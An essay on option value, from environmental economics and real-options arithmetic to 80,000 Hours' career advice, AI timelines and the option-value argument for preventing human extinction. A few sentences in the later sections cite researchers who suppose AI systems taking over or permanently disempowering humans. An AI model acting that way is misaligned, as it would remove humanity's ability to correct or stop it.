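# Option value: keeping choices open in careers and longtermist strategy

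## How economists calculate the value of waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A landowner who leaves an old forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but one who clears it cannot bring it back, whatever biologists later learn about it. The standing forest therefore has a value beyond the walks and wildlife it provides today. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how to define and calculate that extra value, and how much it should count in a decision.

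Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of the movement, gives career advice. Many people in the same circles accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Writers in these circles borrowed the term "option value" from economics and used it in career advice and in arguments for preventing human extinction. But the term has at least three meanings in economics, and a choice can have option value in one sense and none in another.

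### Three meanings of one phrase

The oldest approach comes from Burton Weisbrod. His *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964) argued that it can make sense to subsidise a service, such as a park or hospital, that no private firm can run at a profit. The owner of a park with something unique in it, such as giant sequoias, might charge every visitor the most that visitor would pay and still not cover the park's costs. The owner would then close it. But some people who have never visited, and perhaps never will, would pay something to know that they could. The owner has no way of charging them, so closing the park may be a mistake for society even though it is sensible for the owner.

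*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts the long dispute that followed. One early critic, Long, called option value "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Consumer's surplus is the difference between what people would pay for a thing and what they do pay, and Long argued that, properly measured, it already included Weisbrod's extra value. Lindsay replied that people were also buying relief from uncertainty, much as they do when they buy insurance.

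Economists later defined Weisbrod's value as the most a person would pay now, for certain, to keep the park available, minus the surplus they can expect from it on average. This definition made the value depend on attitudes to risk. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that it was never negative, Schmalensee concluded a year later that it could be positive or negative, and Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, reconciled the two results. By the time of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, economists generally agreed that it can be negative. For example, someone who would visit only in prosperous years must also pay the fee in lean years, when money is short and the park is no use to them, so they may offer less than the visits are worth on average.

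Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered a planner who faces an irreversible step and expects to learn more about its consequences. Even a planner who is not risk-averse and cares only about the average outcome does better by learning first, because learning allows a different choice in the cases where the step would turn out badly. Arrow and Fisher called this value of learning while waiting "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from Weisbrod's idea. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later worked out its properties.

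In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) give an example with partly invented numbers. A wild relative of corn grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, and breeders might use it to create a perennial crop if the land isn't cleared first. They put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. Based on those averages alone, a planner would develop the land if doing so had any advantage in the present period. But the chance to learn whether the plant is useful was worth $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its present advantage exceeds that amount.

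Economists calculate the value of waiting using the theory of real options, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They treat a firm's opportunity to invest as similar to a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm has to compare the value of investing now with the value of the best it could do by waiting. The difference is the net value of waiting.

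### Acting now, waiting and learning

We can distinguish these last two ideas with three quantities. Let A be the value of acting now, W0 the value of waiting when no news will arrive, and W1 the value of waiting when news will arrive before the next chance to decide. Each is an average over what might happen, in today's money, and assumes that the decision maker will later choose as well as possible given what she then knows.

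- Value of learning while waiting = W1 − W0
- Net value of waiting = W1 − A

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the two values this way, using different symbols. W1 − W0 is never negative, since a decision maker can always ignore the news and do what she would have done without it, but W1 − A can be. They differ by A − W0, the loss from delaying the project and learning nothing.

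Dixit and Pindyck's standard example is a factory that costs $1,600 to build and produces one widget a year forever, starting at once, with no running costs. The firm cannot get the $1,600 back once it has built the factory. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of $1 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $10 today.

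If the firm builds now, it spends $1,600, sells one widget for $200 and then expects an average of $200 a year, which is worth $2,000. So A = −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600. If it waits a year but must still decide without new information, it gets the same expected gain a year later, so W0 = 600/1.1 = 545.

The firm could instead wait to see the price before deciding whether to build. At $300 a widget, the factory is worth $3,300 on the day it opens, a gain of $1,700 over its $1,600 cost. At $100, it is worth only $1,100, so the firm doesn't build. If the firm waits, the expected present value of the investment is therefore W1 = 0.5 × 1,700/1.1 = $773.

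The value of learning while waiting is therefore $227, because the firm avoids a one-in-two chance of losing $500, discounted by a year. Waiting also delays a project that was worth having, which reduces the net value of waiting to $173. This is still positive, so the firm should wait.

Suppose next that the first year's widget sells for $400 and everything else stays the same. Only a firm that builds now can make that sale, so A rises to 800 and the other two figures don't change.

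| | First sale brings $200 | First sale brings $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting now (A) | 600 | 800 |
| Waiting without learning (W0) | 545 | 545 |
| Waiting with learning (W1) | 773 | 773 |
| Value of learning while waiting (W1 − W0) | 227 | 227 |
| Cost of delay (A − W0) | 55 | 255 |
| Net value of waiting (W1 − A) | 173 | −27 |

Learning is still worth $227, but the firm should build today. Building now is the better choice once the first sale is worth more than about $373. So a positive option value does not by itself show that one should wait. People who say that a course of action "has option value" have usually shown only that waiting is worth more with learning (W1) than without it (W0). The decision depends on whether W1 is also greater than the value of acting now (A).

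Economists have made mistakes about this too. In 1984 Freeman objected that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had mistaken the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative, for the value of learning. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that planners should always wait, and had written that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Fisher later argued that the environmental and real-options values were equivalent, and Mensink and Requate corrected him in 2005.

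Part of the trouble is the choice of baseline. In the factory case, $545 of the $773 is what a factory built next year is worth to a firm that learns nothing. Traeger calls this part the "simple option value" and keeps it separate from the value of learning. Measuring the value of learning against giving up the project altogether would include it. Economists also use the same term for different quantities. In the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, the term in effect means the gain from waiting over the better of two immediate commitments, to develop now or to preserve for ever. This is essentially the quantity Dixit and Pindyck calculate, although the term comes from Arrow and Fisher.

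Dixit and Pindyck's own figure measures what the firm gains from being free to postpone. It can't be negative, because a firm that is free to postpone needn't do so. With the $400 sale it is therefore zero, whereas W1 − A is −27. W1 − A is more informative for deciding what to do, because when it is negative, its size shows how much a decision maker would lose by waiting.

### What has to be true for waiting to pay

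Zhao, in *Real Options and Environmental Economics*, gives four conditions: the payoff is uncertain, delaying lets one learn more, delay is possible, and the step is impossible or costly to reverse. Any of these conditions can fail, which affects the calculation.

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the decision-maker will learn something that could change the decision. If nothing will be learned, W1 equals W0 and delay only loses value. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, considers a smaller factory, whose widgets sell for $100 now and for either $150 or $50 from next year, and varies the cost of building it. At $800 the firm should wait, because waiting is worth $386 and building now is worth $300. Below $642 it should build now. Between $550 and $642 learning the price still has some value, but not enough to justify waiting. Below $550 the factory would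 pay for itself even at the low price, so even accurate news about the price would be worth nothing.

The better the information people expect to get, the stronger their reason to keep open the choices it could inform. Graham-Tomasi (1993) applies this to tropical forests in *Quasi-Option Value*, arguing that the prospect of better research on the forests' value is a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people think.

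The value of waiting also depends on where new information comes from. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, but sometimes only development can provide it. An oil company that wants to know whether there is oil under the seabed off California has to drill, and will learn nothing by waiting. In a 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann conceded to Freeman, and to Miller and Lad, that the case for some development is then stronger. How much development is justified depends on how much is needed to get the information. If one exploratory well is enough, the argument supports drilling that well and leaving the rest of the field for later. Fisher and Hanemann thought the older assumption was closer to the truth for most environmental decisions, since botanists can study a plant without anyone bulldozing its habitat.

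The step must also be hard to undo. If the firm could sell its factory at cost, it would build today, collect the $200 and sell if the price fell. Few investments can be resold at cost. A steel plant makes only steel, so its resale value falls when demand for steel does. Even office computers and trucks sell for well below their purchase price, so nearly every investment is partly irreversible.

Finally, waiting has value only if the opportunity lasts. Patents and mineral leases expire, and competitors move in. Suppose a firm that delays building the $1,600 factory might lose the market to a rival. Waiting is worth $773 if the opportunity lasts and nothing if it doesn't, while building now is worth $600. Building now is therefore the better choice if the risk of losing the market is more than about 22 percent. I would not call a risk of that size remote in most markets.

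### How this differs from the value of information

Decision theorists already had a related idea, the value of information, which is how much someone gains by making her best choice with a piece of news rather than without it. Fisher and Hanemann explain in their 1989 paper that the value of learning while waiting is a conditional version of this, because it assumes that one has waited. With the $200 first sale, next year's price news raises the firm's prospects from $600 to $773, so the information is worth $173, while learning while waiting is worth $227. With the $400 sale, the firm does best to build today and has no use for next year's price, so the information is worth nothing, but learning while waiting is still worth $227. The value of learning while waiting is never less than the value of information, at least when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions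 need modifying when a developer can choose any level in between.

A firm can sometimes buy information instead of waiting for it. Suppose a forecaster could tell the firm today what next year's price will be. The firm would build at once if the news was good and never if it was bad, and could expect to make $800. It would pay up to $200 for the forecast if it had to decide today, but only up to $27 if it could wait, because it would learn the price in a year anyway. Waiting is one way to get information, and other ways may cost less than the delay.

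The size of these values outside textbooks is much less clear. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, in which some respondents had the prospect of voting again a year later, produced larger figures. Zhao estimates that the cost of committing early was 25 to 57 percent of what people would have paid without a chance to learn more, though their answers responded only weakly to how uncertain the benefits were. These studies are weak evidence for any general rule about whether the values are large or small.

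### When precaution is hard to undo as well

In the forest and factory examples, only one of the two choices is irreversible, but in climate policy both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that the two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy support opposite decisions. Power companies that install scrubbers, and firms that scrap working machines for more efficient ones, cannot get the money back if the damage turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and some ecosystems will not recover, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

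Pindyck's simplest model illustrates how much sunk costs can matter. Society can make a single, unrecoverable payment to end its emissions, while the harm done by each unit of pollution rises and falls at random. If the future were certain, society should pay as soon as the harm avoided was worth the cost. Under uncertainty, it should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that break-even level, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no trend in the harm and random swings of about 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the harm must reach twice the break-even level. If the pollutant stays in the air longer, each unit does more harm, which lowers the break-even level and favors paying sooner.

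Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension. One may want to emit less today in case the damage is lasting, or to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. In an earlier Kolstad model, which Pindyck summarises, faster learning lowers the optimal level of initial emissions if controlling them involves no sunk cost. If some of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower that level.

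Many economists had taken Arrow, Fisher and Henry to have shown that the prospect of better climate science is a reason for stronger action now. Epstein (1980) had worked out one set of conditions under which that conclusion holds and another under which the opposite holds, but *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither. When Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model, the prospect of learning called for less abatement now under most of the assumptions they tried. A model from the 1990s is not a sound basis for today's climate targets, but the result has a plausible explanation. A firm that has built its factory can't act on news about the price, so learning raises the value of waiting but not the value of building now. A country that goes on emitting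 can still cut harder later if the news is bad. Learning then raises the value of both emitting and abating now, so its effect on abatement depends on which gains more.

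## Keeping options open in a career

Someone choosing a first job faces a problem similar to the firm's in the factory example. She can commit to one path now, or take a job that leaves several paths open while she finds out what she is good at and what most needs doing. 80,000 Hours has recommended both at different times. Two of its early articles, the later from about October 2014, favored flexibility. By the end of 2017 its staff thought they had emphasized flexibility too much, and their career guide now warns readers against trying to "keep your options open".

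### The early case for flexibility

The older article, 80,000 Hours' *How important is keeping your options open?*, argued that anyone trying to do good would probably want to change course later. People retiring at the time had started work when nuclear war was the big issue and few worried about climate change. People also learn what they are good at mainly by trying jobs, and their values might shift. But the main reason was that researchers had recently begun to compare causes systematically, and 80,000 Hours expected them to know much more within a few years. The article concluded that flexibility mattered at least as much as a job's immediate impact for most effective altruists, and several times as much for some.

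The article bases these numbers on its own small poll of people who had worked on such comparisons. They estimated that the top recommendation of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would be 50 to 300 percent more effective in two years. On those figures, someone who couldn't switch causes would soon be losing 30 to 70 percent of her possible impact each year. Over ten years, someone who could keep switching would have six times as much impact, roughly the result if effectiveness doubles every two years.

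This is weak evidence. The respondents were forecasting the success of their own field, and 80,000 Hours later acknowledged that they were probably biased. They were also forecasting the value of donations, and a donor can switch charities more easily than a malaria researcher can switch fields. The article itself said it was unclear whether careers would follow the same pattern.

The article also raises the objection that if people learn which causes are best by working on them, somebody has to commit, just as the oil company has to drill to learn anything. The author replied that most of this knowledge would come from research. That may be right about causes, but it doesn't apply to personal fit, which the article says people discover by trial and error.

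80,000 Hours' 2014 page *Why and how to keep your options open* recommended building career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, savings and reputation that improve a person's later opportunities. It favoured the kinds that many employers and causes value, such as a degree from a top university or savings. It also recommended taking career steps in a sensible order. For example, academics usually have to start soon after finishing a PhD, so a student curious about other work should try it before or during the degree. The page also suggested starting in corporate jobs such as consulting, because moving from there into the social sector is easier than going the other way.

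### Adding a cost to the model

An appendix to the 2014 page has a toy model of a 40-year career, divided into eight five-year periods. A worker who never changes jobs produces one unit of impact in each period, for a total of 8. If a job twice as good appears after five years and she is free to take it, she produces 1 + 7 × 2 = 15. If her options double in value every five years, she produces 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 255.

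This model assumes that flexibility has no downside and that a worker who stays in the same job gets no better at it in 40 years. Suppose instead that specialising raises her impact to 1.5 from the second period on. Her total impact is then 1 + 7 × 1.5 = 11.5. A flexible worker gives up that gain for a probability p that the option with double the impact appears, so her expected total is 8 + 7p. Flexibility is better only if p is above 50 percent.

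In the previous section's terms, learning is worth 7p to the flexible worker, and the cost of delay is the 3.5 units she loses by not specialising. 80,000 Hours' comparison of 15 with 8 shows only that a better job is worth having if she can take it.

Specialists can change jobs too. Suppose the specialist can retrain when the better job appears, producing nothing for five years and 2 units in each of the remaining six periods. Her total in that case is 13, so her expected total is 11.5 + 1.5p. Staying flexible then has the higher expected total only if p is above about 64 percent.

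| Chance that the better job appears | Flexible worker | Specialist who can't switch | Specialist who can retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.75 | 11.5 | 11.88 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.25 |
| 75% | 13.25 | 11.5 | 12.63 |
| 100% | 15 | 11.5 | 13 |

The total of 255 is large enough to outweigh any plausible downside of flexibility. But it requires seven doublings in a row, each into a job that the same person can get and do well, and half of the impact comes in the last five years of her career. Few real careers seem to be like this.

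### Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list of the organisation's errors, includes an entry on career capital from its December 2017 annual review. Some of 80,000 Hours' most engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship, which staff thought were rarely the best start for someone focused on the organisation's top problems. Staff put this down partly to misunderstanding, but also admitted that they had "put too much emphasis on flexibility". They had listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a ranking of careers.

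The entry distinguishes flexible career capital, useful in many paths, from narrow career capital, useful in only a few. A consultant's general business training is flexible, while a biosecurity researcher's contacts are narrow. Someone who already knows which problem she wants to work on will usually gain more from the narrow kind, and she can often get it in a job that does good right away. The staff also thought that organisations in some priority fields valued having a committed worker now much more than having the same worker a few years later. This is the weakest of their reasons, because a year later they warned readers not to rely on their survey figures about it.

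80,000 Hours went further in later advice on management consulting, estimating that people who could get an offer from a top consulting firm had at least a 65 percent chance of finding something better if they searched more widely. Consultants spend much of their time learning about large companies in their clients' industries, and they mostly meet other consultants and corporate staff. The organisation had also become more confident about which problems mattered most, and had noticed that graduate study in economics or a job in policy leaves good fallbacks too.

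By then, its staff had watched former advisees for about seven years. A number had taken prestigious corporate jobs and later returned to work aimed directly at doing good. The flexibility argument should have helped these people most, but in most cases they did not seem to have gained more useful skills, or to have risen faster, than those who had done such work all along. They weren't clearly worse off either. However, nobody assigned these people to their jobs at random, and the comparison leaves out those who joined a bank and stayed there.

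*The career and the community* (2019) criticizes the shift toward specific skills. It argues that people often become influential because of their career capital in general, not primarily because of a particular skill. For example, a senior civil servant who takes up a new cause brings her rank and contacts with her. This is a good reason to value success in almost any field, but it isn't a reason to take a job only because it keeps options open.

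In *3 key career stages*, part of a series it stopped updating in 2023, 80,000 Hours explained how the old advice went wrong in practice. People put off thinking about which path was best. They stayed in jobs they knew they didn't want, or picked a middling option over one that might go very well. The podcast listing for *How to make your career plan* (2023) tells readers not to keep their options open at all.

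In the 2026 version, 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan*, the replacement has three stages. People first explore, testing promising paths until they have a reasonable guess about which to pursue. They then build the career capital that will take them furthest along that path, and later use it on the problems they care about. They also write down a Plan A, some nearby alternatives as Plan B, and a Plan Z that would pay the bills if everything went wrong, and review these plans every 6 to 24 months. One example is Megan Cansfield, who wanted to advise on international AI agreements. Her Plan B was a consulting firm specialising in Asia or another public-sector job, and her Plan Z was a return to corporate investigations.

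Much of the early advice remains. Readers are still encouraged to try small tests of different paths and, if it is easy to move from one path to another but hard to move back, to start with the one that is easy to leave. Those who are still very uncertain after exploring should build the best transferable career capital they can, which is close to what the 2014 page told everyone to do. The biggest change was that the staff had become more confident about which problems were most important, which lowers p in the model, and had come to think that specialising brought greater benefits.

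That confidence could be misplaced, so a fallback helps. In 2017 the organisation encouraged some people to move toward AI safety research, and in early 2018 experts told it that the entry bar might be higher than it had said. Most of these people were in graduate school for machine learning, which also prepares students for AI policy and engineering, so they had other options even though they had specialised.

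### What college students learn by enrolling

Economists have measured option value more carefully in education than anyone has in careers. Stange (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, begins with a puzzle about American men. Their lifetime earnings net of tuition hardly rise with the first three years of college and then jump with the fourth, yet 28 percent of male high school graduates start college and leave before finishing the fourth year. If they had known they would leave, most would have done better not to start.

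A simple example shows why they might enroll anyway. Suppose the first two years of college leave a student $10,000 worse off, and the last two will be worth either $40,000 or minus $40,000 to him, with equal probability. If he had to commit to all four years in advance, he would expect to lose $10,000 and would not enroll. If he can leave after two years, he expects to gain 0.5 × 40,000 − 10,000 = $10,000, so he enrolls. Half the students in his position will drop out $10,000 poorer, but enrolling was still the right decision for all of them.

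Stange fitted a fuller model to the college transcripts of a cohort of American men. In the model, students learn about their ability from their grades. Illness, family trouble and job prospects also affect whether they continue. He estimated that the average high school graduate would pay $14,900, in 1992 dollars, to be able to decide year by year instead of committing in advance. That is 14 percent of the total value of the opportunity to attend college, or 32 percent for those who found going and not going about equally attractive. About 60 percent of the option value comes from what students learn in the first year.

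These figures depend on the model's assumptions and cover only men choosing how long to study, a much narrower decision than choosing a career. But they support exploring by committing to something for a while, since students in Stange's model learn about college only by going. They also get most of this information early. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* similarly advises people to explore most at the start of their careers, when they give up the least by trying things and have the most time to use what they learn, and to be more willing to quit.

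Being able to choose when to study is also valuable. Yang (2025) estimates, again from a model, that college would lose a quarter of its total welfare value if people could not start late or leave for a while to work. The option to attend later matters more to people who start out less advantaged.

Students seem to underestimate the value of being able to drop out. Gong, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2020) found in *Perceived and actual option values of college enrollment* that the value implied by students' own expectations was on average 65 percent smaller than the actual value. *Relaxing the Rational Expectations Assumption*, which draws on the same survey data, traces the gap to overconfidence. The students had a fairly accurate idea of how much they would learn about their future income during college, but they vastly underestimated their chance of dropping out, which made the option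 seem less valuable to them.

### Paying too much for open doors

In other settings people overpay for options. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Players had 100 clicks. A click inside a room paid a random amount, averaging 3 cents in every room, while moving to another room used a click and paid nothing. In one condition, the doors stayed open throughout. In the other, each door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 clicks without a visit.

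Players whose doors could disappear switched rooms 16.70 times on average, compared with 7.47 times for the rest. They gave up 14 percent of their possible profit, while the others gave up 8 percent. Since the rooms paid the same on average, the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay, but the players didn't know that and had some reason to look around.

Shin and Ariely therefore ran the game again with 105 people in six groups, letting some practise first and telling others that the averages were identical. These players switched less overall, but disappearing doors still made them switch more. Shin and Ariely found no sign that the effect was smaller, though with so few people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Their last experiment suggested that players disliked losing an option more than they valued flexibility.

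The experiments show that people will pay to save an option merely because it is about to vanish. A graduate with an expiring offer from a prestigious firm is in a similar position, though a game played for pennies is not good evidence of how long people will stay in consulting. The students in the Berea study made the opposite error, perhaps because they hardly considered dropping out, whereas the players could watch their doors shrink.

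People may also enjoy what they choose less if they can change their minds. In Gilbert and Ebert (2002), *Decisions and Revisions*, 64 Harvard students took a photography course, made prints of two of their own photographs and gave one up. Gilbert and Ebert told some students that they could swap the prints during the next few days and others that the choice was final. Over those days, students who could swap reported liking their prints less than those who couldn't. Other students, asked to predict how much they would like their prints, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. In a later study with art posters, most participants preferred a choice they could change.

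Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people make the best of what they can't change and keep looking for faults in what they can. Someone who treats every job as provisional may likewise keep looking for faults in each one. But a job can turn out worse than a photograph can, and the experiment couldn't measure the benefit of being able to leave a miserable job. The finding supports reviewing a plan once a year and otherwise leaving it alone more than it supports giving up the ability to change it.

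### When there may not be time to build career capital

The benefits of career capital come late, so its value depends on how much time is left to use it. Many people who work on AI risk expect AI to transform the world within years, and some conclude that they should act at once. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, described three scenarios for AI progress in a May 2026 interview with the organization. AI companies might automate AI research within a couple of years, leading to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any job done at a computer) by about 2030. Bottlenecks might delay automated research until the early 2030s. Or the current approach might stop yielding gains, and progress would then plateau, possibly for several decades.

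The case for acting as if the shortest scenario were true is that it is the most dangerous and the most neglected, so each person's work counts for more. Todd counters that people need time to build their abilities. A student who starts college now may not have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as useful. Because ability grows with time while the influence of each extra person shrinks, Todd thinks the best year to aim for is somewhat later than the shortest scenario. Younger people should lean further toward the medium scenario, while established people have less to gain from more preparation and can concentrate on the short one.

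Suppose a student can start work now or train for five years, and there is a 20 percent chance that the decisive period will be over before she finishes training. If that happens, work done now counts three times as much, because so few people will be doing it. Starting now is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Training is worth 0.8 times the factor by which it increases her usefulness, so it is the better choice if it makes her more than 1.75 times as useful as she would otherwise be. If the chance is 50 percent, training has to make her more than four times as useful. A tenfold gain would justify training in either case, but many master's degrees would add too little in both, especially since people who start work also improve.

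In hindsight, Todd himself seems to have lost out by keeping his options open. Around 2015 and 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers that it was a good time to work on AI. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement, partly because its members could move to whichever cause turned out to matter most. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice, since many who did are senior in the field. Still, the flexible choice was reasonable given how uncertain he was.

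The philosopher Toby Ord warns against planning around any single date for the arrival of transformative AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. Given those odds, a PhD, a major career change or a book can still be worth starting, even though it may come too late. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. Slow projects make less sense for anyone who expects transformative AI much sooner than he does.

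In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether people have the most influence if AI comes soon. They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future it saves, and they think that future would be better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, by 29 percent in Taylor's estimate and 54 percent in MacAskill's. Their main reason is that a sudden, early transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on the 2027 world only if she could cut it there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

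MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. Funders probably don't, because it takes time to spend large sums well. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favor timelines of more than ten years. They say the same exercise on a different day could have put the short timeline first, so nobody should choose a degree based on these percentages. They also left out how likely each scenario is. Someone who could reduce the risk equally in both scenarios, but thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, should still plan mainly for 2027.

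## Human survival and lock-in

Human extinction would be permanent, whereas someone who picks the wrong career can usually retrain, though this takes time and money. Several philosophers base an argument for preventing extinction on this difference, and they intend it to persuade even people who doubt that the future will be worth having.

### Surviving in order to decide later

Nobody knows for sure what is ultimately valuable, or whether the future will contain more good than bad. If humanity survives, later generations can study both questions and change course if the answers are discouraging. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. This requires preventing any existential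 catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a permanent, drastic failure to develop in a desirable way. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future", though he thought a much smaller population was a more realistic choice. Rozendal quotes both passages in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (2019) before criticising this argument for survival.

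History gives some reason to expect that people will learn. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill pointed out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally committed. He thought people today are probably making mistakes just as bad, and so should put a lot of weight on gaining moral information and keeping options open. He called this "one additional argument" for avoiding extinction over the next few centuries.

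MacAskill also described the state he wanted society to reach, a "long reflection" in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview he suggested a million years. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord made it the second of three stages, after reaching safety and before acting on what people have learned. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never intended an exact proposal but still wants something close to it.

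MacAskill thought humanity would lose very little by delaying, like someone who spends a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a 10,000-year delay is the same share of that time as about seven hours of an eighty-year life, which still seems reasonable.

In its strongest form, the argument applies even to someone who thinks the future is slightly more likely to be bad than good, because humanity could keep a good future and abandon a bad one, like the firm that builds its factory only if the price rises.

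### Who would be able to stop a bad future

Rozendal sorts possible futures by whether humanity is able to change course and whether it is motivated to. Humanity has the option to avert a bad future only if both are true, because learning that the future is bad is useless to people who can't stop it or don't want to. But people who are wise enough to see that things are going badly, decent enough to care and coordinated enough to act will seldom live in a terrible world. Terrible worlds are more likely to come from great power without wisdom or coordination.

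Lukas Gloor made this objection in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). He argued that if we leave moral philosophy and the prevention of suffering to our descendants, people will act on concern about suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued the same year that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, and that such agents would make worse decisions than people would today. Winston collects these passages in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023) and asks why a world would be so dystopian if its inhabitants could reflect carefully and agree to end it.

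These critics worry most about s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose beginner's guide to s-risks Winston also quotes, describes two ways in which people who would want to prevent such suffering could lose control. Settlers might leave for other stars before humanity has done enough moral reflection, and the distances between them could then make coordination very hard. Or AI systems might permanently disempower humans and cause the suffering themselves.

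A small model shows how much depends on who is in control. Let a good future be worth +1, a bad one −1 and stopping 0. Let q be the chance that the future is bad, and r the chance that people in a bad future can and will stop it. Survival is then worth

(1 − q) − q(1 − r) = 1 − 2q + qr

The option to stop adds the last term, qr. If q is 40 percent, the option adds 0.4 if people always stop a bad future, but only 0.02 if they stop one in twenty. If q is 55 percent, survival has positive value only if r is above about 18 percent.

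| Chance that people stop a bad future (r) | Value of survival if q = 40% | Value of survival if q = 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 5% | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Even this overstates the option's value, because it uses the same r for every bad future. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a mildly bad future, worth −0.2, whose inhabitants have a 50 percent chance of stopping it, and a 10 percent chance of a terrible one, worth −3, whose inhabitants have a 1 percent chance. The option is worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 in the first case and 0.1 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.003 in the second, for a total of 0.033. Multiplying the average chance of stopping, about 38 percent, by the total expected harm of 0.36 would give 0.136, about four times the correct value.

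People might also end a future that was going well. Rozendal points out that a small group could use the same option for bad ends. In the first version of the model, with q at 40 percent and r at 5 percent, about a 3.3 percent chance of wrongly ending a good future cancels all the value the option adds.

None of these critics recommends extinction. Winston explicitly rejects raising the risk of it, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz titled their article *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. With q at 40 percent in the model, survival is worth having even if nobody can ever stop a bad future. The critics want more people to work on making the future better if humanity survives, and to start preventing the worst outcomes now.

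### What is left of the argument

Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. He distinguishes upside-focused moral views, which attach great importance to achieving very good futures, from downside-focused ones, which in practice give priority to preventing bad futures. He rejects the argument, made by some people, that a credence of 1 to 20 percent in upside-focused views is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority because survivors could sort out the ethics later. But he grants that this argument becomes highly relevant once that credence is reasonably large.

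He gives several reasons. Even a world that had completed a long reflection would still have some risk of terrible outcomes to reduce. Its inhabitants might discover something that fundamentally changes their views, for instance about ethics in an infinite universe. And if many people come to hold upside-focused views after careful thought, that may be a sign that the future is better, by the standards of those views, than it looks today.

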